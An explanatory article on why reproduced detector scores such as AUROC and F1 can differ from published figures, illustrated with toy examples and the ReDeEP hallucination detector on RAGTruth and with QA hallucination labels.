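# Why a detector's reproduced score can differ from the AUROC in its original paper

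## What a detector's published score depends on

A detector is a classifier that flags something unwanted in the text or behaviour of an AI system, such as a false statement, a lie, harmful content, or a jailbreak attempt (a prompt that tries to get round a model's safety training). It gives each item a score, and a higher score means the item is more likely to be unwanted. Companies run detectors on users' messages to a chatbot and on its replies. Researchers use them to measure how often a model errs or deceives. The paper that introduces a detector usually sums up its quality in one figure, very often the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfectly separating unwanted items from the rest.

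People who try the detector later may get a different score from the published one. A bug or a misprint can cause this, but the scores can also differ when neither side has made a mistake. In *Performance metrics in machine learning*, Baygin, Dogan and Tuncer (2026) point out that a reported score depends on the test set, the threshold, the averaging rule, the unit of evaluation and the software, although readers take it to be a property of the model alone. These effects are mostly arithmetic and can be shown with eight scored items.

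### From scores to metrics

Suppose a detector of false statements gives these scores:

| Statement | Actually | Score |
|---|---|---|
| A | false | 0.9 |
| B | true | 0.8 |
| C | false | 0.7 |
| D | false | 0.4 |
| E | true | 0.4 |
| F | true | 0.3 |
| G | true | 0.2 |
| H | true | 0.1 |

The three false statements are the positives, the items the detector should flag, and the five true ones are the negatives. The share of positives in a dataset is its prevalence, or base rate, which is 3/8 here. The detector flags every statement that scores above a chosen threshold. At a threshold of 0.5, it flags A, B and C. It correctly flags two of the three positives, a true-positive rate (TPR, also called recall) of 0.67, and wrongly flags one of the five negatives, a false-positive rate (FPR) of 0.20. Two of its three flags are correct, so its precision is 0.67.

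F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall. In counts it equals 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN), where TP is the number of positives caught, FP the number of negatives flagged and FN the number of positives missed. In this example, F1 is 4/6, or 0.67. Lowering the threshold to 0.35 makes the detector flag D and E as well. The TPR rises to 1, precision drops to 0.60 and F1 rises to 0.75, though the detector and the data are the same. In a larger version of this comparison, Baygin and colleagues chose thresholds by five common rules on a validation set and applied them to one set of scores for 2,000 test cases. The TPR ranged from 0.78 to 0.95 and F1 from 0.52 to 0.74.

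The F1 formula leaves out correctly classified negatives, so F1 depends on which class is called positive. With the true statements as positives and the threshold still at 0.5, F1 is 0.80 instead of 0.67. In an example from Baygin and colleagues, the same 1,000 decisions give an F1 of 0.727 with one class as positive and 0.984 with the other. Some papers report macro F1, the average of the two classes' F1 scores, which is 0.73 for the eight statements.

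AUROC doesn't require choosing a single threshold. It is the area under the ROC curve, which plots the TPR against the FPR as the threshold moves from the top score to the bottom. This area equals the probability that a random positive scores above a random negative, with ties counting as half, so it can be computed by counting pairs. The three positives and five negatives form 15 pairs. A outscores all five negatives, C outscores four (all but B), and D outscores F, G and H and ties with E, which counts as 3.5. The total is 12.5 out of 15, an AUROC of 0.83. When a benchmark contains several tasks, a paper may compute one pooled AUROC over all the items, which also counts pairs with a positive from one task and a negative from another.

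The precision-recall curve comes from the same sweep of the threshold but plots precision against recall, and AUPRC is the area under it. A common estimate of that area is average precision, which sums the precision at each threshold, weighted by the recall gained there. In the example, precision is 1 at A, 2/3 at C and 3/5 at D (which is tied with E). A, C and D each add a third of the recall, so average precision is 0.76. A paper may also set the threshold to allow a stated false-positive rate, such as 1%, and report the share of positives caught, called TPR at fixed FPR. Five negatives are too few to measure TPR at a 1% FPR, because a single false positive gives a rate of 20%.

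A detector's score also depends on the benchmark's granularity, which is the unit that annotators label and detectors score. The unit may be a token (a word or piece of a word), a span of text, a sentence, a single claim or a whole response. Changing the unit changes the score even when the underlying decisions stay the same. Baygin and colleagues constructed 700 short segments from ten participants. Accuracy was 0.857 when calculated across all segments but 0.691 when averaged per participant, because three participants with many segments dominated the pooled count.

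### Recomputing, rerunning and testing on new data

"Reproducing" a score can mean several things. The easiest is to recompute the figure from the released scores and labels. *What is Reproducibility in Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning Research?* (Desai, Abdelhamid and Padalkar, 2024) separates an experiment's outcomes, meaning its raw results, from the analysis of those outcomes. Recomputing repeats only the analysis, so if the figure differs and the files are the right ones, the cause must be the metric, the threshold, the averaging or the software.

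The choice of software can affect a score more than one would expect. Baygin and colleagues summarised the precision-recall curve of the same predictions in two ways, as average precision and as the area under straight lines between the points. With fine-grained scores, the results were 0.354 and 0.353. After they rounded the scores to seven distinct values, the results were 0.230 and 0.412. A detector that prompts a language model for a rating on a short scale produces similarly coarse scores.

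A second team can also rerun the original code on the original data. Raff, Benaroch and colleagues (2024), in *What Do Machine Learning Researchers Mean by "Reproducible"?*, reserve the word "reproducibility" for this. The score can still vary with random seeds, library versions and hardware. Desai and colleagues cite an extreme case, in which 16 identical training runs of one small network ended with accuracies between 8.6% and 99.0%. A detector's score can vary much less in this way if its developers publish the trained weights than if every user trains it from scratch.

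Testing the detector on new data can change the prevalence, the labels, the difficulty of the items and the unit all at once. Raff and colleagues use "adaptability" for running the original code on new data, and "replicability" for a different team using different code, different data or both. Of the 101 papers on scientific rigour that they reviewed, only 4% dealt mainly with adaptability. A lower score on new data contradicts the original paper only if the paper claimed that the detector would generalise.

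The terminology doesn't help tell these jobs apart. Desai and colleagues cite a review that found 34 definitions and readings of "reproducibility" and related terms, and they point to two traditions that use "reproducibility" and "replicability" with the meanings swapped. A reader therefore learns almost nothing from "we could not reproduce the AUROC" without knowing which of these jobs the writer attempted.

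### How prevalence moves F1

Write π for the prevalence, t for the TPR and f for the FPR. Out of every n items, the detector catches πtn positives, misses π(1 − t)n, and wrongly flags (1 − π)fn negatives. Put these counts into the F1 formula, cancel n, and the result is

F1 = 2πt / (π(1 + t) + (1 − π)f).

Li (2024), in *Area under the ROC Curve has the Most Consistent Evaluation*, derives an equivalent expression. The formula shows how far F1 can travel while the detector behaves in exactly the same way towards each class. Take a detector that catches 90% of positives and wrongly flags 10% of negatives, and beside it a stricter one that catches 60% and wrongly flags 1%:

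| Prevalence | F1 at t = 0.9, f = 0.1 | F1 at t = 0.6, f = 0.01 | F1 from flagging everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.90 | 0.75 | 0.67 |
| 10% | 0.64 | 0.71 | 0.18 |
| 1% | 0.15 | 0.46 | 0.02 |

The first detector's F1 score falls from 0.90 to 0.15, even though its ROC curve is the same in all three rows, because false positives far outnumber true positives when prevalence is low. Among 10,000 items at 1% prevalence, it catches 90 of the 100 positives but also flags 990 of the 9,900 negatives.

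The last column sets t and f to 1, which reduces the formula to 2π/(1 + π), the F1 of a rule that flags every item. At a prevalence of 80% this rule scores 0.89, so a detector with a published F1 of 0.85 on such a dataset does worse than flagging everything. A reader therefore needs to know the prevalence to judge whether an F1 is good.

Comparing the first two columns shows that the ranking of the detectors changes with prevalence. The lenient detector scores higher at 50% prevalence, and the strict one scores higher at 10% and 1%. *On Model Evaluation under Non-constant Class Imbalance* (Brabec, Komárek and colleagues, 2020) demonstrates such reversals for F1 and AUPRC, and warns that an author could pick the prevalence at which a favoured method comes out ahead. It recommends measuring the TPR and FPR as exactly as possible, then calculating precision for any prevalence of interest as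 πt / (πt + (1 − π)f). It advises against discarding test examples to match real-world prevalence, because having less data makes the estimates noisier.

### When AUROC stays the same and when it moves

Copying every negative among the eight statements ten times leaves the AUROC at 0.83, because the positives win 125 of the 150 resulting pairs, but average precision drops from 0.76 to 0.43. When Baygin and colleagues used 99 copies of each of 100 negatives, AUROC stayed at 0.866 while average precision fell from 0.884 to 0.354. Richardson, Trevizani and colleagues (2024), in *The receiver operating characteristic curve accurately assesses imbalanced datasets*, simulated three classifiers at ratios of 1:1, 1:9 and 1:99, a thousand times each, and each classifier's median AUROC held constant. In Li's simulation of 156 data scenarios and 18 metrics, AUROC varied least as prevalence changed.

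These results are solid, but they all come from simulations that vary only the class mix and hold fixed either how scores are distributed within each class or how the inputs relate to the labels. Baygin and colleagues note that real score distributions rarely stay fixed when prevalence changes, so a metric that is unaffected by class mix is not guaranteed to transfer between datasets. If the new negatives look more like positives, or the new positives are subtler, AUROC will change.

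A standard model makes it possible to say by how much. Let negative scores follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and positive scores the same distribution shifted up by d. A random positive minus a random negative is then normal with mean d and variance 2, and the chance that this difference exceeds zero is

AUROC = Φ(d/√2),

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z. *Problems and shortcuts in deep learning for screening mammography* (2023) gives this proof in a few lines. The model also fixes the TPR at any FPR. To flag only 1% of negatives the threshold must sit 2.33 standard deviations above their mean, and positives clear it with probability Φ(d − 2.33). At d = 2 the AUROC is 0.92 and the detector catches 37% of positives at 1% FPR. At d = 1 the AUROC is 0.76 and it catches 9%.

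Now suppose a new benchmark replaces half of the negatives with harder ones, whose scores centre on 1 instead of 0. AUROC is an average over pairs, so it falls to the average of 0.92 and 0.76, or 0.84, even though the detector and the prevalence are the same. A user who kept the old threshold would still catch 37% of positives, but the false-positive rate would rise from 1% to about 5%.

If the two classes differ in spread, AUROC alone doesn't determine performance at low FPR. *Receiver Operating Characteristic (ROC) Curves* (2018) gives the true-positive rate at a false-positive rate of p as Φ(μ + σΦ⁻¹(p)) and the AUROC as Φ(μ/√(1 + σ²)), where σ is the spread of the negatives relative to that of the positives and μ is the distance between the means in units of the positives' spread. At 1% FPR, a detector with an AUROC of 0.92 catches 66% of positives if the positives are twice as spread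 out as the negatives, but only 7% if the negatives are twice as spread out as the positives.

### The dispute over AUPRC

That gap is one reason for the long argument over whether AUPRC suits rare positives better than AUROC. *The Precision-Recall Plot Is More Informative than the ROC Plot* (Saito and Rehmsmeier, 2015) argues that ROC plots can mislead on imbalanced data because viewers misread specificity, which is one minus the FPR. An FPR of 1% looks small, but with 99 negatives to every positive it produces about as many false alarms as there are positives. *Evaluating Supervised Machine Learning Models* (2026) also warns that AUROC can mislead under severe imbalance. *Wolff-Parkinson-White Detection at 471:1 Class Imbalance* (2026), on a rare heart condition, selects models by average precision and also reports AUROC.

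McDermott, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance*, reject the general claim. Their first theorem writes both areas as averages over the positives. Take the score of each positive in turn as the threshold s, and let E stand for the average over positives:

AUROC = 1 − E[FPR(s)]

AUPRC = 1 − (1 − π) · E[FPR(s) / share of all items scoring above s]

For the eight statements, the three false-positive rates are 0, 0.2 and 0.3 (counting the tie as half). Their average is 0.17, and one minus that is the AUROC, 0.83. AUPRC divides each rate by the share of items above the threshold. That share is small near the top of the ranking, so a false positive there lowers the score far more. By the second theorem, correcting one wrongly ordered pair of neighbours in the ranking raises AUROC by the same amount wherever the pair sits, but raises AUPRC more the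 higher the pair sits. On this account, the choice between the metrics depends on how much one cares about errors at the top of the ranking, not on how rare the positives are.

McDermott and colleagues recommend AUROC when the relative harm of misses and false positives is unknown, or when misses do more harm. They recommend AUPRC for cases such as picking candidate molecules for expensive laboratory tests, where false positives waste money and only the top of the list is used. They also object to AUPRC on fairness grounds. When one subgroup has a much higher prevalence than another, and the scores are calibrated for the lower-prevalence subgroup, the single correction that most improves AUPRC will tend to be in the higher-prevalence one. Their synthetic experiments supported this. On four real datasets, the evidence was mixed where the groups' prevalences were close and clearer where they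 were further apart. They also looked for the origin of the belief that AUPRC is superior under imbalance, and found 424 papers that assert it, 167 of them without a citation.

*Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (2024) also defends AUROC, with reservations. It sees "no grounds to call AUROC misleading," but adds that AUROC does not tell the full story and that no value of it marks a model as useful. Brabec and colleagues, however, observe that regions of high FPR, where nobody would run a classifier, can dominate the area. Richardson and colleagues suggest computing the area only up to an FPR of, say, 10%. In their simulations, this partial AUROC distinguished two classifiers that the full AUROC could not, and it stayed constant as prevalence changed. The 2024 paper objects to partial AUROC as well, because the tolerable FPR itself depends on prevalence.

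AUROC is better than AUPRC for comparing a reproduced score with a published one, because AUPRC depends on the dataset's prevalence. Richardson and colleagues tried subtracting the chance level, dividing by it and rescaling, but none of these removed the dependence. AUPRC remains popular because of a fair objection to AUROC, which is that a monitor that reads mostly innocent traffic has to work at a low FPR, and AUROC gives that part of the curve no special weight. TPR at a fixed FPR addresses this objection without depending on prevalence, and it can be converted into precision once the user knows the prevalence in deployment. For example, if the detector with d = 2 and an AUROC of 0.92 were set to 1% FPR on traffic with 1% positives, about 27% of its flags would be correct.

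### A score belongs to a detector and a benchmark together

Belikova and Rykov (2026), in *Mycelium*, put the general situation into a formula. Their subject is hallucination detection, the search for false or unsupported content in a language model's output, but little in the formula is peculiar to it. A benchmark is a bundle of six things, B = (D, p, g, L, λ, μ): the distribution of instances D; their provenance p, which records whether the errors arose naturally, under conditions arranged to elicit them, or by construction; the granularity g; the label space L; the annotation rule λ, by which items get their labels; and the metric μ. The score of a detector d is then

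S(d; B) = the average over D of μ(ℓ̂, ℓ), with ℓ̂ = Π(d(x, y, E)).

The detector reads an input x, a model's output y and whatever evidence E the benchmark supplies. The step Π converts what the detector returns into the form the benchmark needs, for example by applying a threshold or merging sentence scores into one score per response. The metric compares the result ℓ̂ with the label ℓ. Taken literally, the average over instances fits accuracy better than AUROC, which averages over pairs, or F1, which is a ratio of totals. But S takes two arguments whichever metric is used, so attributing a score to the detector alone omits one of them.

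According to Belikova and Rykov, scores from different benchmarks are directly comparable only if the meaning of the target, the granularity, the label space, the conversion step, the metric and the distribution of instances are all "sufficiently compatible". How compatible they must be depends on the size of the difference one wants to explain. The harder negatives above lowered AUROC by 0.08 through D alone, so a gap of 0.08 between two papers whose negatives come from different sources is no evidence that either paper is wrong.

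## A hallucination detector on RAGTruth: pooled AUROC, per-task AUROC and F1

In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a language model receives source documents along with a request and is supposed to answer from them. Models still add unsupported details or contradict the sources, and RAGTruth is a widely used benchmark for detectors of such errors. One detector, ReDeEP, has a published AUROC of 0.73 on RAGTruth. A second team reran it and also got 0.73, but when they computed the AUROC separately for each of the benchmark's three tasks, they got 0.40, 0.64 and 0.58. These results are consistent, because a pooled AUROC can be higher than the AUROC on every individual task.

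### The benchmark and the detector

*RAGTruth* (Niu, Wu et al., 2024) contains 17,790 responses, written by six models to the same 2,965 prompts. The prompts cover three tasks. For question answering, a model answers an everyday question from three retrieved passages. For summarisation, it condenses a news article. For data-to-text writing, it describes a restaurant or nightlife business from a JSON record and up to three customer reviews. Two annotators independently marked the hallucinated spans in each response, and a response with any such span counts as a positive. A detail missing from the source counts as a hallucination even if it may be true. The annotators agreed on whether a response contained a hallucination 91.8% of the time. They found hallucinations in 69% of data-to-text responses but in only about 30% of answers and summaries.

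*ReDeEP* (Sun, Zang and colleagues, 2024) is based on the idea that a model hallucinates when it relies too much on what it memorised in training and too little on the sources. Its detector runs the response through a language model and takes two measurements from the model's internals.

The external context score comes from attention heads, the components that let a model draw on earlier tokens. For each response token and each selected head, ReDeEP takes the 10% of source tokens that the head weights most, averages their final-layer vectors, and computes the cosine similarity between that average and the vector of the current token. The parametric knowledge score comes from the feed-forward layers, which researchers believe store much of a model's factual knowledge. ReDeEP converts the model's internal state into a probability distribution over the vocabulary just before and just after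 a layer, and measures how far the distribution has moved (as a Jensen–Shannon divergence). The score of a response is then

H = average over tokens of (α · sum of parametric knowledge scores − β · sum of external context scores),

where the sums run over the selected layers and heads. Sun and colleagues chose the heads, the layers and the weights α and β separately for each model and dataset. For Llama-2 7B, a chat model from Meta, the RAGTruth settings are one head, ten layers, α = 1 and β = 0.2. A variant compares chunks of text instead of tokens and has a slightly higher published AUROC, 0.746 against 0.733.

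Both figures hold up on rerunning. Chen, Padmanabhan and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection*, obtained 0.747 for the chunk version with the official code, and Dubanowska, Żelaszczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution*, obtained 0.732 for the token version. Dubanowska and colleagues then split the token version's results by task:

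| Model | Pooled | Data-to-text | Question answering | Summaries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 7B | 0.73 | 0.40 | 0.64 | 0.58 |
| Llama-2 13B | 0.82 | 0.67 | 0.65 | 0.53 |
| Llama-3 8B | 0.75 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.56 |

The pooled figure is the highest in every row. The data-to-text figure of 0.40 is below 0.5 but compatible with chance, because only 27 data-to-text responses are clean, which gives it a standard error of about 0.06. For Llama-2 7B, only the question-answering figure is clearly above 0.5.

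### How pooling raises the AUROC

The cause is the cross-task pairs that a pooled AUROC also counts. Suppose that in task X four of five responses contain hallucinations, and in task Y one of five does:

| Task | Scores of hallucinated responses | Scores of clean responses |
|---|---|---|
| X | 0.95, 0.85, 0.80, 0.75 | 0.90 |
| Y | 0.30 | 0.50, 0.40, 0.20, 0.10 |

Within X, the detector orders one of four pairs correctly, for an AUROC of 0.25. Within Y, it orders two of four correctly, for an AUROC of 0.50. Pooling the tasks gives 25 pairs, 17 of which contain one response from each task. Of these, 16 pair a hallucinated response from X with a clean one from Y, and the detector orders them all correctly because it scores everything in X higher. It gets the other cross-task pair wrong. In total it orders 19 of 25 pairs correctly, so its pooled AUROC is 0.76 even though it is no better than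 chance at either task. Subtracting 0.9 from every score in X leaves both per-task AUROCs unchanged but lowers the pooled AUROC to 0.16.

Esfandyaridoulabi, Arkoh and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction*, write this as a formula:

pooled AUROC = w · within + (1 − w) · cross.

Here w is the share of pairs in which both members come from the same group, "within" is the AUROC over those pairs, and "cross" is the AUROC over the rest. If group u has P_u positives and N_u negatives, w is the sum of P_u · N_u over the groups, divided by the product of total positives and total negatives. In the example, w is 8/25, within is 3/8 and cross is 16/17.

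They study how to predict whether an AI agent's attempt at a task will fail, and a group is one agent's repeated attempts at one task. With thousands of groups, w is below 0.0007 in their main datasets. On one of these, a predictor that knows only how often each group fails has a pooled AUROC of 0.945 and a within-group AUROC of exactly 0.5. *It's the Problem, Not the Path* (2026) derives the same formula for reasoning problems and notes that there are no within-group pairs when each problem has only one attempt. It also warns against building such a baseline by scoring each attempt with the success rate of the other attempts at the same problem. Every failed attempt then outranks every successful one at that problem, so the within-group AUROC is 0.

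Pooling can also lower the AUROC. In a simulation from *Problems and shortcuts in deep learning for screening mammography*, the combined AUROC fell below the true one when most negatives came from the source that the model scored too high. *Evidence Graph Consistency in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) argues that pooling hid a signal on RAGTruth because its score was related to hallucination in opposite directions for different model families. This is possible in principle, but the evidence is thin, because the AUROC is 0.556 when pooled and 0.524 and 0.509 within the two groups of models.

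### Applying the formula to ReDeEP

Hallucination rates for Llama-2 7B differ widely by task. Dubanowska and colleagues report rates across the whole corpus of 86% for data-to-text, 52% for question answering and 46% for summaries. Their tables also include classifiers that flag every test response, so the precision of these classifiers equals the hallucination rate in the test set. That rate is 82% for data-to-text, 35% for question answering and 34% for summaries, or 123, 52 and 51 of the 150 responses per task.

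These counts give 50,624 pairs, of which 13,466 are within a task, so w is 0.27. ReDeEP's three task AUROCs average 0.55 when weighted by number of pairs. Its pooled AUROC is 0.73, so the AUROC over cross-task pairs must be 0.80. Cross-task pairs therefore account for 0.22 of the 0.23 by which the pooled AUROC exceeds chance.

A perfect detector would order every cross-task pair correctly, so doing well on these pairs isn't suspicious in itself. To test how much of that performance requires any knowledge of the response, Dubanowska and colleagues used a baseline that ignores the response and flags every data-to-text item and nothing else. It catches 123 of the 226 positives and wrongly flags 27 of the 224 negatives. The AUROC of a yes-or-no rule is (1 + TPR − FPR)/2, which is 0.71 here. By construction, the baseline scores 0.5 within every task, but it scores 0.79 on cross-task pairs, almost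 level with ReDeEP's 0.80.

The rule reaches a pooled AUROC of 0.81 for Llama-2 13B, against 0.82 for both the token and chunk versions of ReDeEP. For Llama-3 8B it reaches 0.73, against 0.75 for the token version and 0.73 for the chunk version. Elsewhere the paper reports 0.71 for the rule on Llama-3 8B, but its hallucination rates imply 0.73. With 450 test responses, the standard error of a pooled AUROC is about 0.02, so most of these gaps are too small to establish that ReDeEP adds anything.

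Dubanowska and colleagues also trained a linear probe, a simple classifier on a model's internal activations, to recognise the data-to-text task from the last layer of Llama-2 7B. The probe reached a perfect AUROC of 1.0, which shows that information about the task is available inside the model. This is unsurprising, because the data-to-text prompt contains a block of JSON. The result doesn't show that ReDeEP, which uses other parts of the model, picks up this information. The near-tie on cross-task pairs is better evidence for that.

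The same imbalance affects the research behind the detector. Sun and colleagues chose attention heads by comparing hallucinated and truthful responses across the RAGTruth training set, and found that 1,006 of Llama-2 7B's 1,024 heads had higher external context scores on the truthful ones. But in the whole corpus, data-to-text accounts for 48% of that model's hallucinated responses and 13% of its clean ones, so a head that only behaves differently on data-to-text's JSON input would also show a gap.

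### Two columns headed F1

On data-to-text, ReDeEP has an F1 of 0.77 and an AUROC of 0.40. The F1 looks respectable only because 82% of the responses are hallucinated. Flagging every response would score 0.90. With a precision of 0.79 and a recall of 0.75, ReDeEP catches 92 hallucinated responses but wrongly flags 24 of the 27 clean ones, so at this threshold it flags a larger share of the clean responses than of the hallucinated ones.

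The results table of Dubanowska and colleagues sets this 0.77 beside an F1 of 0.45 for SAPLMA, an older detector that trains a classifier on a model's activations. Read at face value, ReDeEP wins easily. But SAPLMA's precision is 0.82 and its recall is 1.00, and the harmonic mean of those is 0.901. The printed value, 0.4505, is half of that. This is what macro F1 gives for a classifier that flags everything, because its F1 on the negative class is zero. ReDeEP's printed F1, by contrast, is the harmonic mean of its printed precision and recall, so it is the positive-class F1. Computing both versions for both detectors puts them on one scale:

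| Data-to-text, Llama-2 7B | Printed F1 | Positive-class F1 | Macro F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReDeEP | 0.77 | 0.77 | 0.43 |
| SAPLMA (flags everything) | 0.45 | 0.90 | 0.45 |

SAPLMA comes out ahead on either definition, without having detected anything.

The AUROC column has a similar problem. For the linear probes that Dubanowska and colleagues trained to detect hallucinations, AUROC equals recall to four decimal places on both question answering (0.6900) and summaries (0.6376). The two match when AUROC is computed from yes-or-no predictions instead of scores and recall is averaged over the two classes. If that happened here, these AUROCs probably understate the probes' performance, and their advantage over ReDeEP within each task (0.64 to 0.69, against 0.40 to 0.64) would be larger than reported. The probes' pooled AUROC is 0.80, so pooling raises their score too.

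The three task rows also don't reproduce ReDeEP's overall F1. Together they give 131 true positives among 200 flags, an F1 of 0.62. The reported overall F1 is 0.70, which corresponds to 153 true positives among 212 flags. The task rows and the overall row must therefore use different thresholds.

Some other published F1 scores are also no higher than a detector would get by flagging every response. In the original RAGTruth results, a prompted GPT-4-turbo has a precision of 64.3%, a recall of 100% and an F1 of 78.3% on data-to-text, which is what flagging every response would give. Half of the pooled Llama-2 7B responses are positive, so flagging them all gives an F1 of 0.67. Sun and colleagues list the same F1 for perplexity (how improbable the text is under the model), which has an AUROC of 0.51. ReDeEP's own F1 scores, 0.70 and 0.72, are only slightly above 0.67.

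Later papers that reuse these scores sometimes mix them up. *Hallucination Detection via Activations of Open-Weight Proxy Analyzers* (2026) compares its detectors with ReDeEP on pooled RAGTruth AUROC and F1. Its baseline AUROCs, 0.733 and 0.746, match those Sun and colleagues report for Llama-2 7B, but its baseline F1 scores, 0.713 and 0.695, match their figures for Llama-3 8B. One of the new detectors has an F1 of 0.698, which is higher than the chunk-level baseline of 0.695 but lower than the 0.719 reported for the chunk-level version on Llama-2 7B.

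### Moving to Dolly and SQuAD

Dubanowska and colleagues next tested how much ReDeEP depends on its settings. Dolly is a smaller set of RAG responses covering summarisation, question answering and information extraction. For Llama-3 8B, the token version uses three heads and thirty layers on RAGTruth but one head and one layer on Dolly. On Dolly, its AUROC was 0.62 with the Dolly settings, below the published 0.67, and fell to 0.50, which is chance, with the RAGTruth settings. On RAGTruth, switching to the Dolly settings lowered its AUROC only from 0.75 to 0.72, but the task rule alone scores about the same there.

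The Dolly result is imprecise. The reported recall of 0.8684 matches 33 of 38, so the test probably included only 38 hallucinated responses, which would give an AUROC of 0.62 a standard error of about 0.06. Still, the detector needs labelled data from each new dataset to choose its heads and layers, so it is not "unsupervised" in the sense a user would hope for.

On SQuAD, a set of questions about Wikipedia passages, ReDeEP with RAGTruth settings had an AUROC of 0.52 for Llama-2 7B and 0.59 for Llama-3 8B. Dubanowska and colleagues present this as a failure to generalise, but their separate SQuAD results give ReDeEP the same two AUROCs, so it apparently did no better without transfer between datasets. The linear probe is stronger evidence of such a failure. For Llama-2 7B, it scored 0.69 when trained on SQuAD and 0.51 when trained on RAGTruth. But the two datasets were also labelled differently.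 A language model checked the SQuAD responses against reference answers, whereas people checked the RAGTruth responses against the sources.

Chen and colleagues found a similar drop on TRIVIA+, their benchmark of human-labelled RAG responses with much longer sources. The chunk version scored 0.59 with Llama-2 7B and 0.60 with the 13B model. Some of the drop occurred because between 14% and 22% of the responses were too long for the GPU's memory and received a default score of 0.5.

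### The case for ReDeEP and for pooling

The evidence supports a modest within-task signal for ReDeEP, but 0.73 is not a good measure of its size. With Llama-2 13B, the token version reaches AUROCs of 0.67 on data-to-text and 0.65 on question answering. Dubanowska and colleagues give no task breakdown for the chunk version, which Sun and colleagues recommend. Sun and colleagues also offer evidence for the mechanism that doesn't depend on AUROC. Disrupting the selected heads and layers harmed the model's predictions on truthful responses more than disrupting neighbouring ones did.

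Pooled reporting suits a team that sends the riskiest responses from all tasks to one review queue, a case Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) consider in *RAGScope*. Such a team needs cross-task pairs in the right order, which pooled AUROC measures, and it benefits from knowing that data-to-text responses are usually wrong. But the task label alone would give it much of the same benefit, so a detector should get credit only if it beats the task rule.

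Pooling can also change which detector looks best. Liu and colleagues tested several measures of word overlap between response and source on RAGTruth, including ROUGE-L, which measures long shared word sequences. Their own detector, RAGScope-E, scored higher than ROUGE-L on pooled AUROC (0.798 against 0.792) but lower on the per-task average (0.706 against 0.715), though neither difference is statistically significant. *Estimating Uncertainty of Omnimodal Large Language Models via External Omnimodal Embeddings* (2026) links such reversals to Simpson's paradox, in which a trend within every group disappears or flips when the groups are merged, and reports the unweighted average over data splits rather than a pooled score.

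The right summary score depends on the decision. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues found that task-level information helps decide where to allocate computing power, while stopping a run early helped only once the within-task AUROC reached roughly 0.84 to 0.93. The pooled AUROC also depends on the mix of tasks. RAGTruth's test set has equal numbers of examples from its three tasks, but a company that only summarises news has no cross-task pairs to raise its score. For that company, the relevant AUROC for the token version of ReDeEP on Llama-2 7B is 0.58.

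## Question-answering detectors when the correctness labels change

A detector's AUROC can change even when the questions, the model's answers and the detector's scores stay the same, because it also depends on which answers are labelled as hallucinated. In *The Illusion of Progress*, Janiak, Binkowski and colleagues (2025) evaluated the same detector outputs against two sets of labels. In the most extreme case, the AUROC was 0.852 with one set and 0.584 with the other.

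### How an answer gets its label

Question-answering datasets usually supply a short reference answer for each question. Models rarely repeat it word for word, so researchers need a rule for comparing the model's answer with the reference. The older rule measures word overlap, often with ROUGE-L. ROUGE-L finds the longest sequence of words that occurs in the same order in both texts. It divides the length of that sequence by the number of words in the answer to get precision, and by the number of words in the reference to get recall. The score is the harmonic mean of the two. Janiak and colleagues count an answer as a hallucination if it scores below 0.3.

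In one of their examples, the question is when *Pride and Prejudice* was written. The reference is "1813", and the model answers "Pride and Prejudice was written by Jane Austen and published in 1813." The shared sequence is one word long, so recall is 1/1 but precision is 1/12. The score is 2/13, or 0.15, so the rule labels this correct answer a hallucination. An answer of n words that contains a one-word reference scores 2/(n + 1), so any such answer of six words or more fails. *Revisiting Hallucination Detection with Effective Rank-based Uncertainty* (2025) uses a threshold of 0.5, so there such answers fail at four words or more. The rule can also accept a wrong answer, as when "23 episodes" scores 0.5 against the reference "24 episodes" and passes.

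The newer rule uses a language model as a judge. Janiak and colleagues gave GPT-4o-mini the question, the references and the answer, and asked it to label the answer correct, incorrect or refuse. They counted refusals as hallucinations, whereas *OpenHalDet* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2026) leaves them out and *CHORD* (2026) groups them with the correct answers. This choice can matter a lot, since Llama 3.1 8B refused 692 of the 3,610 questions in NQ-Open, a dataset of real Google queries, when the prompt included example answers.

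### The same scores against two sets of labels

Janiak and colleagues tested detectors on NQ-Open, TriviaQA and SQuAD, with answers from Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B. Three of the detectors are widely used:

- Perplexity, the measure of improbability that also appeared in the RAGTruth results, is the exponential of the average negative log-probability of the answer's tokens.
- Semantic entropy samples several answers to the same question (ten in this study) and groups those that mean the same thing. It adds up the probabilities in each group and computes the entropy over the groups. If all the answers agree, the entropy is zero.
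- EigenScore also samples several answers, but it compares the model's internal activations instead of the texts. It uses the eigenvalues of their covariance matrix to measure how widely the answers are spread.

The table gives AUROCs with ROUGE labels and then with judge labels, for prompts without example answers. The detector in the last row uses only the length of the answer.

| Detector | Mistral, NQ-Open | Llama, NQ-Open | Llama, TriviaQA |
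|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 0.852 → 0.584 | 0.709 → 0.700 | 0.733 → 0.789 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.836 → 0.729 | 0.778 → 0.742 | 0.769 → 0.832 |
| EigenScore | 0.873 → 0.669 | 0.816 → 0.686 | 0.752 → 0.734 |
| Answer length | 0.934 → 0.634 | 0.834 → 0.616 | 0.760 → 0.691 |

Replacing ROUGE labels with judge labels also changes the detectors' ranking. On Mistral's NQ-Open answers, the top-ranked of the three detectors changes from EigenScore to semantic entropy.

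The paper's headline figure is a drop of "up to 45.9%" for perplexity. That percentage is the 27-point loss divided by the new score. As a share of the old score, the loss is 31%.

Averaged over the three datasets, all three detectors lose more with Mistral's answers than with Llama's, and the two rules also disagree more about Mistral's. Mistral's accuracy on NQ-Open is 7.8% by ROUGE and 39.0% by the judge, so at least 31% of the labels changed. Llama's two accuracies on the same questions are closer, at 24.2% and 43.2%. But the drop doesn't depend only on how much the rules disagree. Mistral's two accuracies are even further apart on TriviaQA, at 29.0% and 64.8%, yet all three detectors lose less there than on NQ-Open. When the prompt includes example answers, which show the model that a word or two is enough, Mistral's ROUGE accuracy on NQ-Open rises to 20.9%, and perplexity loses 17 points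 instead of 27.

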